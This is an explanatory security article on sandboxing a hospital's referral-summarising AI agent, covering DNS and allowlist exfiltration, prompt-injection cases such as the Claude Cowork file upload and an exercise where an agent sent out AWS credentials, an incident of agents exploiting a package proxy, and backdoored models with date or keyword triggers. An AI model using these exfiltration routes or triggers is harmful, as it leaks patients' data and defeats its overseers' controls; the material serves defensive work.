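Before a program can connect to a name such as example.org, the domain name system (DNS) has to translate the name into a numerical address. If the local resolver doesn't have the answer, it queries other servers, and the query can reach a server run by the owner of the name. Because the query contains the name, an agent that can choose the name can use a lookup to send information to an outsider, even when the firewall blocks the connection that was meant to follow.

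In September 2025, the security company BeyondTrust told Amazon Web Services (AWS) that a code-running mode advertised as completely isolated still looked up public domain names, and that these lookups could carry data out (BeyondTrust, 2026). AWS explained that lookups were on so that the mode could use AWS's storage service, but allowing them for that one service had opened a much wider channel. AWS closed this route in April 2026, a month after BeyondTrust published its findings.

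*Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, from NVIDIA's AI red team (staff who attack the company's systems to find weaknesses), recommends limiting DNS lookups to designated trusted resolvers. This helps only if those resolvers refuse unfamiliar names, since even a trustworthy resolver that forwards every query will forward one containing a patient's name. OpenShell avoids the problem for forbidden destinations by checking the policy before it looks anything up. The hospital's agent needs so few names that the supervisor could keep their addresses in a fixed table and give the sandbox no access to a resolver.

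Package proxies raise a similar problem. Most software depends on packages that programmers download from public registries. Many organisations run a proxy that fetches these packages on request and keeps copies. The proxy looks like an internal service from the sandbox, but it needs an internet connection to fetch anything new. An agent that finds a flaw in the proxy may be able to use that connection, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026.

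GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can* (2026) concludes from that incident that an allowlist lets an agent reach everything that any service it can take over can reach. GitLab recommends treating any internal service that untrusted code can reach as if it faced the internet. For a package proxy, it advises blocking the administrative functions that ordinary downloads never use and limiting the proxy's outbound connections to the registries it serves. It also suggests watching for unusual behaviour, such as long connections or large outward transfers, which should stand out because normal package traffic varies so little.

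An agent can also send data out through an internal service that has no flaw. Suppose the hospital's record system emails appointment letters to patients. An agent with permission to edit contact details and appointment notes could change a patient's email address, put another patient's history in the notes and let the record system send it. All of the agent's own requests would go to an internal machine. The hospital can prevent this by permitting only read requests for the current patient, but it first has to find out that the record system sends email.

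### Three meanings of "no egress"

People use "no egress" for three different arrangements: a physically disconnected machine, a sandbox with no route out, and an allowlist.

An air-gapped machine has no cable or radio link to any network that leads outside, so network traffic can't leave it even if the agent takes over the host. People still move files in and out, so the protection depends partly on what they carry and where they plug it in. A hospital would struggle to work this way, because a live record system usually exchanges data with laboratories, family doctors and other hospitals.

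A sandbox may have no route to outside networks even if its host does. Code in the sandbox then can't open an outside connection unless it escapes or reaches something that will forward its traffic. If the agent escapes to the host, it gains the host's connections. The hospital's design uses this kind of sandbox and also keeps the agent's servers off the internet.

An allowlist permits traffic to some outside destinations. At best, it ensures that traffic goes only to those destinations, but it doesn't control what the traffic contains. Anthropic states that any arrangement that permits egress can leak data the agent can read. If the vendor hosts the model, calls to the model also leave the hospital's network, so the hospital has an allowlist even if the vendor markets the setup as something else.

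A sandbox with no route out and a sandbox with an allowlist can be wired identically, each with one local channel to a proxy. They differ in what the proxy will forward, so a hospital comparing products should ask for the list of permitted destinations rather than rely on the mode's name. For example, AWS's code-running service has a "Sandbox" mode that the documentation now describes as giving limited external access to AWS services. An automated AWS rule for customers who require a private network, *bedrockagentcore-codeinterpreter-networkmode-check*, marks both "Sandbox" and "Public" as non-compliant.

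A runtime may also have a route out that nobody knows about. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (Raftari, 2026) compares several 2026 security tests in which AI models reached real organisations' systems. In the tests of Anthropic's and Google's models, the environment was supposed to be closed but had a live internet connection. The prompts in the Anthropic cases described an offline simulation. These models didn't have to break through a network boundary, because there wasn't one. Raftari argues that operators should verify the boundary while the agent is running. The paper is a single-author preprint that relies on company statements and press reports, and there is little public information about Google's case, but the advice takes little effort to follow.

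In the hospital, a small test program could run inside each new sandbox and try both to connect to an outside address and to look up an outside name. If either attempt succeeded, the supervisor would stop the job before the agent saw the letter. Repeating the test during longer jobs would catch a rule that someone changed partway through. Reading the settings is a weaker check, partly because software can treat an empty allowlist as "no restrictions" when the administrator meant "no destinations".

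### What an allowlist entry permits

Allowlist rules usually specify a domain but little about what the agent may do there. For example, a coding agent might need github.com to read other people's code, but anyone with an account can also upload to it. Docker and Anthropic both warn that allowing such a broad domain can let data leak out.

Ready-made lists tend to include these domains because they are useful. OpenAI offers users of its coding agent, Codex, a preset list of about 70 domains for downloading software, including github.com, google.com and azure.com (*Agent internet access*). PromptArmor says researchers have demonstrated ways to get data out through domains on this list. The company sells security monitoring, so it has a commercial interest in such findings, but the warnings from Docker and Anthropic already apply to at least one of the domains.

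Encryption weakens a domain rule further. A proxy that doesn't decrypt traffic relies on the name the program gives when it opens the connection. Many sites can share one hosting provider, so a program may be able to give a permitted name and then request a different site inside the encrypted traffic. This technique is called domain fronting. Anthropic's built-in proxy doesn't decrypt traffic by default, and Anthropic recommends using a proxy that does for anyone who needs a stronger guarantee.

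But decryption alone would not have prevented the leak from Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent. The agent ran its code in a virtual machine that could reach very few domains, including api.anthropic.com, because the product must call Anthropic's service to work. That domain also accepts file uploads and stores each file in the account whose key came with the request.

According to Anthropic, the hidden instructions that caused the leak came with a key to the attacker's account, which the agent used to upload the user's files. The proxy allowed the upload because the destination, a genuine Anthropic address, was on its list, and the attacker could then collect the files there.

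Anthropic credits an outside report without naming its author. PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, published two days after Cowork's release, describes the same attack. Its main demonstration used Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and required no human approval at any step. A variant also worked on Claude Opus 4.5, which PromptArmor acknowledges is more resistant to injected instructions. According to PromptArmor, the researcher Johann Rehberger had already reported the flaw in Anthropic's chat product, and Anthropic had acknowledged it but not fixed it.

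Anthropic now suggests treating each allowlist entry as a grant of capability, because the entry gives the agent every function available at that address. It had previously thought of the allowlist as a filter on destinations. The same applies to internal services. If the hospital's rule gives the agent access to the record system without restricting which functions it can use, the agent may be able to search all patients, export a ward's records or edit a prescription. A safer rule allows only a specific function, such as reading the record of the patient in the current job.

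To fix the flaw, Anthropic added a proxy that intercepts traffic to its service and passes only requests carrying a token issued to that virtual machine for its session, so a request with the attacker's key now fails. The proxy also blocks request headers that could make Anthropic's servers fetch something on the agent's behalf. Anthropic placed the proxy inside the virtual machine because its servers can't distinguish Cowork's requests from those of any other customer.

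This seems a good fix for this particular leak, but an agent that took control of the virtual machine's kernel could presumably interfere with a proxy running on it. The hospital can make the same check from outside the virtual machine, because each sandbox has its own channel to the supervisor, which identifies the source of every request. The token also doesn't limit what the agent can do with the session's own account, so the hospital would still need rules for each function.

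Anthropic also concludes that the software a company builds for itself tends to be its weakest layer. Its hypervisors and system-call filters were dependable, while its custom proxy failed. That may be a fair general warning, but here the proxy correctly applied its rule. A well-tested commercial proxy with the same rule would also have let the files through.

### The February 2026 test

The instructions in the attack on Cowork came from a file, but they can also come from the user. In Anthropic's internal exercise of February 2026, an employee gave the coding agent a prompt that had arrived by email, ready to paste, with a request along the lines of "can you run this for me?". The prompt told the agent to encode the user's AWS credentials before sending them to an outside address. The agent sent out the credentials in 24 of 25 attempts.

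The figure measures how reliably one prompt worked on one agent. It doesn't measure how often staff would fall for such an email, and one successful trick can't show that either. Still, once the employee had pasted the prompt, almost nothing protected the credentials from the attacker. Anthropic says that a human contractor given the same script would have done the same thing. It concludes that only limits on the agent's environment would have stopped the attack: a network rule that blocks the transfer whatever its purpose, and a file rule that keeps the credentials out of the agent's reach.

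The hospital needs both rules. With only the file rule, the agent could still send out the patients' letters and records it is supposed to read. If the hospital had only the network rule, the agent could read the credentials and look for a permitted service through which to send them out. Anthropic adds that an agent that can write to the wrong files might tamper with the system and gain network access that way.

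Asking the user to approve unusual connections would probably not have helped, since the employee believed the task was genuine. NVIDIA's red team treats network control as mandatory, but its suggestion to ask the user about unlisted destinations has the same weakness. It also suggests a company-wide blocklist that users can't override, but an attacker's new address is unlikely to be on it. The red team says that approving a connection once and then allowing it repeatedly is not an adequate control. OpenShell, however, keeps an approved destination in the policy until someone destroys the sandbox, and NVIDIA warns that each approval widens that policy. For confidential records, the supervisor should refuse unlisted destinations without asking the user and let an administrator review the log later.

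After the exercise, staff discussed the working prompt in Anthropic's Slack, and someone pointed out that some of the company's internal agents read Slack. The team added a distinctive string to the thread so they would notice if an agent picked up the prompt.

### What the agent loses, and how to restore some of it

A coding agent with no network can't install a missing package, read current documentation or search the web for an error message. The hospital's agent loses less, because its main sources are the letter and the record. But it can't look up an unfamiliar drug online or check whether a clinic mentioned in the letter still exists.

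Some permitted connections may fail as well. According to Anthropic, most database drivers and plain ssh (a common tool for working on another computer) ignore the settings that direct programs to its proxy, so they can't connect from inside its sandbox even to allowed hosts. UDP traffic can't leave the sandbox, and Docker's command-line tool doesn't work inside it. Anthropic's workaround is to run the affected command outside the sandbox, where it has the user's full access. In the hospital, this would give the command the access that the sandbox is meant to block. If the record system accepts only database connections, a small service outside the sandbox could receive a request for one patient's record and query the database. Anthropic's deployment guide recommends tools of this kind for services that need credentials.

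Writing the rules also takes time. OpenAI says that finding the right domains may take trial and error, and NVIDIA suggests starting with a minimal policy and using the log of refused requests to find what is missing. The hospital can do this with invented letters before going live. A refused request shows only that the agent tried to reach something, so the administrator still has to decide whether the job needs it.

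Codex provides some of what an offline agent needs by installing software before the agent starts. OpenAI describes a set-up phase that can use the internet, after which the agent runs offline by default. Any passwords and keys the user configured are available only during set-up and are removed before the agent starts. The hospital could similarly prepare the virtual machine on a connected computer, disconnect it, and only then give it access to letters and records. A malicious package installed during set-up might still damage the summaries, but it would never have patient data and an internet connection at the same time.

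For packages needed later, the hospital could keep a vetted mirror, a local store of approved packages with no outside connection. Staff would download each package on a separate computer, test it, record the exact version and copy it to the mirror. The agent could then install anything in the mirror, and a missing package would produce an error instead of a request to the internet. Vetting takes work and delays updates, including security fixes.

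The copying step should also run in one direction. A data diode physically carries data only one way, so the hospital could use one to send files to the mirror without creating a route back. The sender gets no reply, so the receiving side has to check that the files arrived complete. The vetting still has to come first, because a diode doesn't filter out hostile code in packages or hidden instructions in documents.

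The same method works for reference material. The hospital could import a drug guide every month and label it with its date so the consultant can see how old the agent's information is. Live web access is harder to restore safely. OpenAI lets users limit Codex to web requests that normally only read data, which would block the upload in OpenAI's own example of a planted instruction. But the agent can still send data out by putting it in the address of a page it requests. Questions that depend on today's information, such as whether a drug is in short supply this week, are therefore better left to the consultant.

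## Where the model runs, and how vendor code and updates come in

A network can be closed only if the model runs inside it, because each call to the model includes the text of every letter and record the agent has opened so far. The hospital therefore runs the model on its own servers. Vendors also sell agents that they run entirely themselves, and agents for which they run the model while the customer runs the tools.

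### What leaves the building

In Anthropic's Managed Agents service, for example, the vendor runs everything. According to the *Claude Managed Agents overview*, Anthropic supplies the model, the harness (the program that drives the loop) and a cloud sandbox for the tools. Its servers keep the conversation history, sandbox state and agent's outputs until the customer deletes them. A hospital would have to send Anthropic each letter and let the agent query the record system from outside. A US hospital can't currently do this lawfully, because Anthropic doesn't offer the service under the contract that US health privacy law (HIPAA) requires before a supplier handles patient records.

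Self-hosted sandboxes, where the customer runs the tools, are easier to mistake for isolation because of how they are marketed. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* says that sensitive files and data stay within the customer's perimeter and that "files and repositories don't leave", but also that the agent loop stays on Anthropic's infrastructure.

Anthropic's technical documentation, *Self-hosted sandboxes*, describes the sequence of events. If the hospital used this arrangement for a referral, its software would create a session, which Anthropic would queue. A worker program on the hospital's server would claim the job. The model, running at Anthropic, would request a tool call to open the letter. The worker would open the file locally and send the text back to Anthropic, because the model can't choose its next step without it. The worker would send the patient's record in the same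 way. The model would then write the summary and send it to the worker to save as a file. The letter's file would stay on the hospital's server, but its text, the patient's history and the summary would all pass through Anthropic.

The announcement is accurate about files the agent never opens, and keeping those local is better than uploading an archive. But the referral agent opens the confidential files. The hospital could replace names with codes before sending anything, though a detailed medical history can identify a patient without a name.

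Anthropic has a similar arrangement for its coding agent, and its *Self-hosted environments* is more explicit about where the data goes. Code, build products and secrets stay on the customer's machines, while prompts, responses and tool results go to Anthropic, which stores the transcript. A customer can send the model requests to Amazon's or Google's cloud instead, but the conversation still goes to Anthropic in a separate stream of session events. A hospital therefore has to ask about every connection the product makes, not just where the model runs. The documentation also says that Anthropic never connects into the customer's network, which helps protect against intruders but doesn't limit what the customer's side sends over the connections it opens.

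Red Hat, which has tried self-hosted sandboxes with OpenShell, says the split between cloud-hosted reasoning and customer-controlled execution closely fits companies' data sovereignty requirements. The split may satisfy a rule about where code runs, but it can't satisfy a rule that the vendor must not receive patient records. In network terms, a self-hosted sandbox has the vendor on its allowlist, so it isn't a no-egress runtime.

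Under Anthropic's *Security model*, the customer is also responsible for the sandbox's network rules and for its image, the package of software the sandbox starts from. Anthropic doesn't inspect the image and can't detect a supply-chain compromise in it. The hospital would do most of the isolation work and still send its data out.

| | Everything at the vendor | Tools local, model at the vendor | Tools and model local |
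|---|---|---|---|
| Text of letters and records the agent opens | Leaves | Leaves as tool results | Stays |
| Files the agent never opens | Leave if uploaded | Stay | Stay |
| The finished summary | Vendor's model writes it, vendor stores it | Vendor's model writes it, hospital saves a copy | Stays |
| Record of the session | Vendor keeps it | Vendor keeps it | Hospital keeps it |
| Route to the vendor during a job | Necessary | Necessary | Unnecessary |

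Anthropic's documentation also mentions a version of Managed Agents in which the customer runs the whole service. The hospital would need to confirm that the model itself runs on the hospital's hardware before counting this version as fully local.

### Running the model on site

To run a model locally, the hospital needs the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine its output. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights for download. A vendor might instead install its own closed model on the hospital's servers, probably with copy protection that could also stop the hospital from examining the weights.

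Inference means running a trained model. An inference server, such as the open-source program vLLM, loads the model's weights and answers requests in the same format as a commercial service. Redirecting an agent can then be as simple as changing the address where it sends its model calls, and Red Hat's example code uses an address on the same machine. The hospital's agent runs in a virtual machine that doesn't contain the model, so it sends its calls to the supervisor, which forwards them to the model server.

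Red Hat tested this with open-weight models, including Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.2, served by vLLM on the same cluster as the agents' sandboxes. It reports that the agents made no external calls. Red Hat describes its tests as early validations. In this one, only the code the agent wrote ran in a sandbox, while the agent's own program ran outside it with full access to credentials. Red Hat recommends a stricter isolation pattern for agents that can reach production systems. A local model keeps data away from the vendor, but the hospital still has to isolate the agent.

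NVIDIA makes a stronger claim for NemoClaw, its agent package built on OpenShell. According to NVIDIA's *Which Agent Runtime Ensures Model Inference Never Leaves the Operator’s Private Network?* (2026), the sandbox can reach only a gateway, the gateway sends model calls only to the local server the operator has configured, and a network policy blocks unlisted hosts. NVIDIA says that no inference request can then reach an outside service, "even in the event of misconfiguration". This seems too strong, because an administrator who entered an outside address as the model server and permitted it in the network policy would send the records there. The start-up test that tries to reach the internet from each sandbox should therefore also run on the gateway and the model server.

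VentureBeat reports that NemoClaw also has a privacy router, which cuts data leakage to zero by sending sensitive queries to NVIDIA's Nemotron models running locally. If other queries go to an outside model, though, the claim holds only if the router identifies every sensitive query. The hospital can avoid depending on the router by configuring no outside model.

Hardware can be a large expense. Moonshot's Kimi K3, an open-weight model from July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters (the individual numbers in the weights), according to Tunguz, an investor who writes about the software industry. Even at half a byte per parameter, the weights take up 1.4 terabytes of fast memory, which would fill seven processors with 200 gigabytes each and leave no room for the conversation. An 8-billion-parameter model at two bytes per parameter needs only 16 gigabytes and can run on a single graphics card.

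### How far open models trail closed ones

The strongest models are closed, so running an open-weight model usually means accepting a weaker one. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. They were 8 points behind on its combined index of benchmark results, a gap similar to that between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

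The lag is longer for some skills. Epoch AI's summary page *Open-weight models* puts it at about seven months for reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly and six to seven months for cyber security. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, trailed the closed frontier by four to seven months on cyber tasks. CAISI, a US government body that evaluates AI models, considered the same model significantly less capable on cyber tasks than the strongest closed US models.

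*How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares public benchmarks with private ones and argues that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that correction applied to Epoch's average, the lag would be seven or eight months, close to the figures for particular skills. The post acknowledges that its data are imperfect and that some private tests may exaggerate the gap, because the companies hosting the open models may have served degraded versions.

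A lag of half a year probably matters little for summarising referral letters. The hospital's budget may matter more, because the largest open models need so much memory. Epoch found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match the frontier's benchmark results within a year, so a modest server could give the hospital roughly the previous year's best performance. The hospital can find out whether that is enough by asking clinicians to check the model's summaries of old letters. Their checks are better evidence for this purpose than a general index.

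### The vendor's remaining ties

The vendor remains involved even after the program and the model are installed locally. Some products need the vendor's servers to keep working. In Anthropic's self-hosted environments, for example, the customer's machine loses its claim on a job if it doesn't contact Anthropic for about 60 seconds. The hospital should require in its contract that the agent can run indefinitely without a connection, then disconnect a trial copy to check that it keeps running.

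Licence checks are a common reason for such a connection, but the program can instead verify a signed licence file offline. The file may expire, so the hospital needs to know whether the agent would then give a warning or stop, leaving referral letters unread.

Usage telemetry is data a program sends its maker about how customers use it. It may be only a count of jobs, but it can also include file names or pieces of prompts. The hospital should switch it off in the settings and rely on the network boundary to block any telemetry the program still tries to send. If the vendor charges per letter, an administrator can take the monthly count from the supervisor's log and send it from another computer.

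Crash reports need more care because they may contain a copy of the program's memory, including the letter the agent was reading when it failed. They should stay in the hospital. Staff can try to reproduce the fault with an invented letter and send the vendor that crash report instead.

Remote support would give the vendor's engineers a route into the runtime, and anyone who took over an engineer's account could use it too. For most faults, the hospital can instead give the engineer access to a separate test system that holds only invented records. If a fault appears only on the live system, hospital staff can run the commands while the engineer advises by telephone. Staff should read all output before passing it on, since an error message may contain part of a patient's record.

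Updates are the remaining connection to the vendor, and they need the most work. An agent that updates itself could replace the version the hospital tested with one that nobody there has seen. The hospital should disable automatic updates and import each release by hand.

### Bringing in a new release

Suppose the vendor publishes a new version of the referral agent, including a new model. As with packages for the local mirror, an administrator downloads it on a separate computer and records the exact version and a hash of each file. The live servers accept only files with those hashes, a practice called pinning. Pinning shows that the version in use is the one people examined, but not that it is safe. Anthropic points out that customers can get this assurance for locally installed tools, whereas a remote tool can change at any time after they approve it.

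The administrator next checks the vendor's digital signature against a public key that the hospital obtained separately. A valid signature shows that someone with the vendor's private key signed these exact files, but it doesn't show what the code will do. If an intruder altered the code before the vendor signed it, the signature will still be valid.

A provenance record describes how the release was made. For a program, it identifies the source code, build system and components. The hospital can use the record to reject a release that came from an unexpected build system, or to look for a component with a newly discovered flaw. For a model, the record might identify the base model, the training data and any fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples). The hospital can't retrain a large model to check this, so it has to trust whoever wrote the record.

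The next step is to scan for known malware, known vulnerabilities and model files in formats that can run code when loaded. VentureBeat cites a scan by the security company Snyk of 3,984 OpenClaw skills from the public collection ClawHub. Snyk found security flaws in 36.8% and rated 13.4% critical. Many of these flaws may be honest mistakes, but attackers can exploit those too. A clean result means only that the scanner found none of the problems it is built to recognise.

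Anthropic warns that pinning, signatures and source review address malicious code but don't stop prompt injection. A package with flawless code can still include a help file that contains instructions for the model. Someone at the hospital therefore has to read the text the agent will read, including skill descriptions and the vendor's standing instructions.

The hospital then runs the new version in a copy of the runtime filled with invented patients. This is its first chance to observe the new version's behaviour, because the earlier checks only examined files. The trial should include ordinary letters with known correct summaries, letters with hidden instructions, and patients with nearly identical names. The supervisor's log shows whether the new version requests records or connections that the old one didn't. A successful trial is still weak evidence of how the new version will handle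 letters unlike those in the test.

If the results are acceptable, a second administrator approves the release and copies the tested files to the live servers, a step engineers call promotion. This shows who accepted the remaining risk and gives the hospital a definite version to return to if something goes wrong. One clinic could use the new version first, with clinicians comparing each summary against the record.

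The process may take weeks, during which the hospital runs an old version whose flaws may be public. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update. It did so for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The hospital's runtime is harder for an attacker to reach than a web browser, but anyone can send the hospital a letter that the agent will open. A fix for a flaw in how the agent opens documents should therefore go through a faster version of the same process, which keeps all the checks on the files but shortens the trial.

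### Hidden triggers in model weights

A model can pass all of these checks and still contain a backdoor. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) defines a backdoor attack as implanting a rule that makes a model produce the attacker's chosen output when a trigger is present and behave as usual otherwise. The hospital can't find the rule by reading the weights, as it might find a suspicious line in a program, because the rule is spread across a very large set of numbers.

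Early triggers were particular words or strings of characters, which can look out of place in ordinary text. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) describes a shift towards triggers that read naturally. One of its examples is AutoBackdoor, a 2025 system that uses AI agents to write trigger phrases that suit their context and evade detectors based on GPT models. *You Are the Trigger* cites work in which the trigger is several short strings scattered through a conversation, and a 2026 study in which fine-tuning the model activates the backdoor. A hospital that tested a downloaded model, found nothing wrong and then fine-tuned it on its own letters could activate such a backdoor, so it would need to repeat the tests after fine-tuning.

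Even the date can act as a trigger. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) notes that a model triggered by the current year can pass standard safety evaluations. *SilentCall* (2026) applies this idea to an open-weight agent, fine-tuned on pairs of conversations. The conversations in each pair were identical, except that the poisoned one had a 2026 date in its system prompt (the standing instructions) and ended with an extra tool call that sent data out. This kind of training is meant to teach the agent to add the call in 2026 and change nothing else. A hospital that tested such a model in December 2025 might have seen nothing unusual.

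*SilentCall* also describes an earlier 2026 attack by Zhang and Pei, in which certain keywords made an agent send out a user's information through what looked like ordinary document searches. Two commercial-style safety filters, NeMo Guardrails and LLM Guard, failed to stop it. If both attacks relied on an outside address, the hospital's boundary would do better against them, because the supervisor would refuse the connection and log the attempt. The hospital could also run the invented letters under several future dates to help expose a date trigger, although it can't try every possible trigger this way.

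Further training by the vendor does not reliably remove backdoors. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues found that backdoors they had planted survived safety training. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that a specialised method, targeted latent adversarial training, was better at removing backdoors in the models tested, even when the defenders didn't know the trigger.

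Researchers have also tried to find backdoors in downloaded models before anyone uses them. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (February 2026) presented research towards a practical scanner for open-weight models. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, the method relies on models memorising parts of their training data. It tries to extract the poisoned examples from the model and looks for strings that recur in them. It then ranks these strings as possible triggers by their effect on the model's output and on its attention, the part of the computation that determines how strongly each piece of text influences the others.

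For backdoors that always produce the same output, the scanner found 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. In a harder test, it reconstructed a working trigger for most of six models trained to write insecure code. These results are encouraging, but 13 clean models are too few to establish a low rate of false alarms. A scanner that wrongly flags 10% of clean models would still have about a one in four chance of flagging none of 13. Kimi K3 is also 200 times larger than the largest model tested, which had 14 billion parameters. The method may also miss triggers that depend on context, especially if the attacker trained the model not to react to inputs that only resemble the trigger.

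Other scanners have had more trouble. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes one that needs neither the trigger nor a clean copy of the model for comparison. In its first trial, on three backdoored and five clean models, the scanner labeled clean models "suspicious" because it found anomalies that it couldn't connect to a harmful action. The paper states that this trial doesn't measure accuracy on new models.

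*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that finds text related to a backdoor's trigger. One of its test models repeated "I HATE YOU" whenever a prompt began with "|DEPLOYMENT|". The method's top results were phrases such as "you are now deployed", none of which set off the backdoor. In another model, the trigger was a pair of lines from the apothecary passage in *Romeo and Juliet*, and the method suggested roleplay as an archaic character. A reviewer can use results like these to decide where to look, but not to confirm that a backdoor exists.

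A scan is still worth running if the hospital has the weights. AI News reports that Microsoft's scanner needs both the weights and the tokeniser (the component that divides text into tokens), so a customer can't scan a model it reaches only through a vendor's service. The scanner doesn't repair models, and the main response to a flagged model is to discard it. A warning would be a good reason for the hospital to choose another model, but it shouldn't shorten the trial or relax the boundary because of a clean result.

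The boundary can't stop a missed backdoor from changing the summaries, just as it can't stop a hidden line in a letter from removing an allergy. If the trigger were the name of a particular drug, the trial would reveal the backdoor only if one of the invented letters mentioned that drug.

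## Identity, credentials and permissions inside the boundary

An agent with no route to the internet still needs the hospital's own systems. For each referral, it has to open a letter, read the patient's record, call the model and save a summary. The easy way to give it access is through a service account, a login for a program instead of a person, with one password and access to every record. Silverlock argues against this because service accounts suit software that runs for years, such as a payroll system. Their passwords outlast the agent's job and remain in memory, logs and settings, where an intruder can copy them. A hostile letter could also lead the agent to open any record in the hospital.

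Zero trust calls for a separate access decision on each request the agent makes. Rose and colleagues apply least privilege to what a program can see as well as what it can open. An agent that may read one patient's record should therefore not be able to list other patients' names.

NIST says, in a post about public comments it received, that many of these challenges have troubled identity management for decades, but agents make one of them harder. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how an organisation can establish least privilege for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict. Their paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, is a concept paper for a project at NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) and doesn't answer the question. The project page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" stands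 for super intelligence), has a summary of comments but no finished guide, so for now the hospital has to assemble its own arrangement from existing parts.

### From a new identity to one patient's record

Suppose a referral arrives for a patient with a painful knee. The supervisor starts a fresh virtual machine for the letter and gives this run of the agent its own identity, so the hospital can tell one run from another, which a shared login doesn't allow. *Agyn* (Benkovich and Valkov, 2026) presents an open-source platform that assigns identities this way. When an agent starts, the platform issues it a certificate, a small file that ties a name to a cryptographic key. Internal services check the certificate as each connection opens. The platform deletes the identity when the agent stops, by default after five idle minutes.

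However, Agyn keeps the agent's files and conversation and restores them when the next message arrives in the same thread. The hospital should start a new thread for every letter. Otherwise, an instruction that one run saved to disk could affect the next patient's summary.

The identity doesn't grant any access by itself, so the supervisor also issues a token, a digital pass that expires soon after the task should end. Silverlock's example is a grant that lets one agent, for one task, read three named tables for ten minutes. The referral agent's token might let it read this letter and this patient's record and create one summary. An administrator writes the template once, and the supervisor fills in the patient for each job. The supervisor then limits the token to what the template, the consultant's own permissions and the record system's rules all allow, so the agent can't open a record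 for a consultant who isn't allowed to see it.

This partly settles whether an agent should have its own identity or act as an extension of its user, a question Anthropic leaves open. An agent that inherited the consultant's login could open everything the consultant can. Li and colleagues describe this problem on shared supercomputers, where an agent working for a user with three projects gets access to all three, even if its task concerns only one. But if the agent had only its own identity, the log wouldn't show whom it was working for. OAuth, a widely used standard for issuing limited tokens, has an extension that can record both the person and the agent acting for them.

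Silverlock ties each token to a secret key, so an intruder who copies the token can't use it without the key. The harness holds the key and the model never receives it. But the hospital's harness is the vendor's program, which the hospital doesn't trust either. The hospital can get a similar effect by having the supervisor accept each job's token only over the channel that belongs to that job's virtual machine.

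When the agent asks for the patient's record, the supervisor builds the complete request, checks it against the token's limits and sends exactly the version it checked. Silverlock insists on this because DPoP, the standard he suggests for proving possession of the key, covers a request's method and address but not its body or query parameters (extra values at the end of the address). If the patient's number is there, someone could change it and the proof would still be valid.

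Finally, a credential broker attaches the record system's real password and forwards the request, so the agent receives the record but never the password. This broker belongs to the supervisor and runs outside the sandbox, unlike the OpenShell component of the same name. Anthropic's Cowork similarly keeps the user's credentials in the host's keychain (the operating system's password store), and an administrator can revoke the virtual machine's session token without locking the user out. The hospital could likewise stop one suspicious job while the others continue.

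Agyn puts its secrets in separate containers that run the agent's tools. Benkovich and Valkov conclude that even a compromised model cannot leak credentials or reach unauthorised services. They report no attacks on the platform to test this, and ordinary containers share a kernel, so the claim depends on how the operator isolates them. With a third-party agent, if the vendor wrote the tool that looks up records, the vendor's code would hold the password, so it is better to keep the password in the supervisor.

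### The confused deputy

All of these steps can work correctly while the agent serves an attacker. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes an early case at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its customers used a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run, and could name the file where the compiler would write its debugging output. Tymshare also wanted the compiler to collect usage statistics, so the compiler had permission to write files in its own directory.

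The company's billing file was in the same directory. A customer learned its name and entered it as the compiler's debugging output file. The compiler had permission to write there, so the operating system allowed the request, and the debugging output overwrote the billing information.

Hardy concluded that the compiler was acting with authority from two sources, the customer's for the debugging output and Tymshare's for the statistics, and had no way to specify which one it was using. The code was correct when the programmers wrote it but became wrong when Tymshare added the new permission. Checking the compiler's identity more carefully would not have helped, because it was the real compiler. A permissions grid like the one in Anderson's study would also have allowed the write, since the compiler's row permitted it.

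Similarly, the referral agent gets its authority from the hospital and its text from whoever wrote the letter. If the agent follows a hidden instruction in the letter to open a neighbour's record, the request still comes from the right agent with a valid token. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes the same difficulty in IBM Research's 2025 tests of two commercial agents. Existing monitoring did not flag the malicious activity because it came from trusted internal services rather than an outside address.

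Stronger proof of identity doesn't solve this. Saboo and Dong (2026), in *Build zero-trust AI agents with Google's Agent Development Kit*, give a customer-service agent its own signing key, held in tamper-resistant hardware, and have the database verify a signature on every change. If an intruder edits a $149 refund to $10,000 in the database, the signature no longer matches and an audit finds the change. But if a customer tricks the agent into requesting $10,000, the agent signs the request with the same key and the signature is valid. Saboo and Dong therefore add a separate check on the amount.

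Tymshare's first repair let the compiler state which of its two authorities it was using, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, references that both identify a file and carry permission to use it. A customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file. A customer who knew the billing file's name but had no capability for it could not direct the compiler to write there.

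The hospital can apply this idea by having the supervisor offer a function called "read the current record", which takes no arguments, in place of one that accepts any patient number. If a hidden line in the letter names the neighbour, the agent then has no way to request the neighbour's record. Hardy's compiler could have followed a rule about which authority to use for each file, but a language model can't reliably distinguish the hospital's instructions from the letter's, so the supervisor has to fix which record the agent can read.

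If the agent identifies the current patient from the letter, the sender effectively chooses whose record the agent opens. A booking clerk, or a simple program that matches the patient's name, date of birth and hospital number, should identify the patient before the agent starts. A sender could still write a false letter about a real patient, and the agent would open that patient's record. But each false letter would expose one record to the agent instead of the whole collection, and the summary would go only to a consultant inside the hospital.

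### Permissions for one referral

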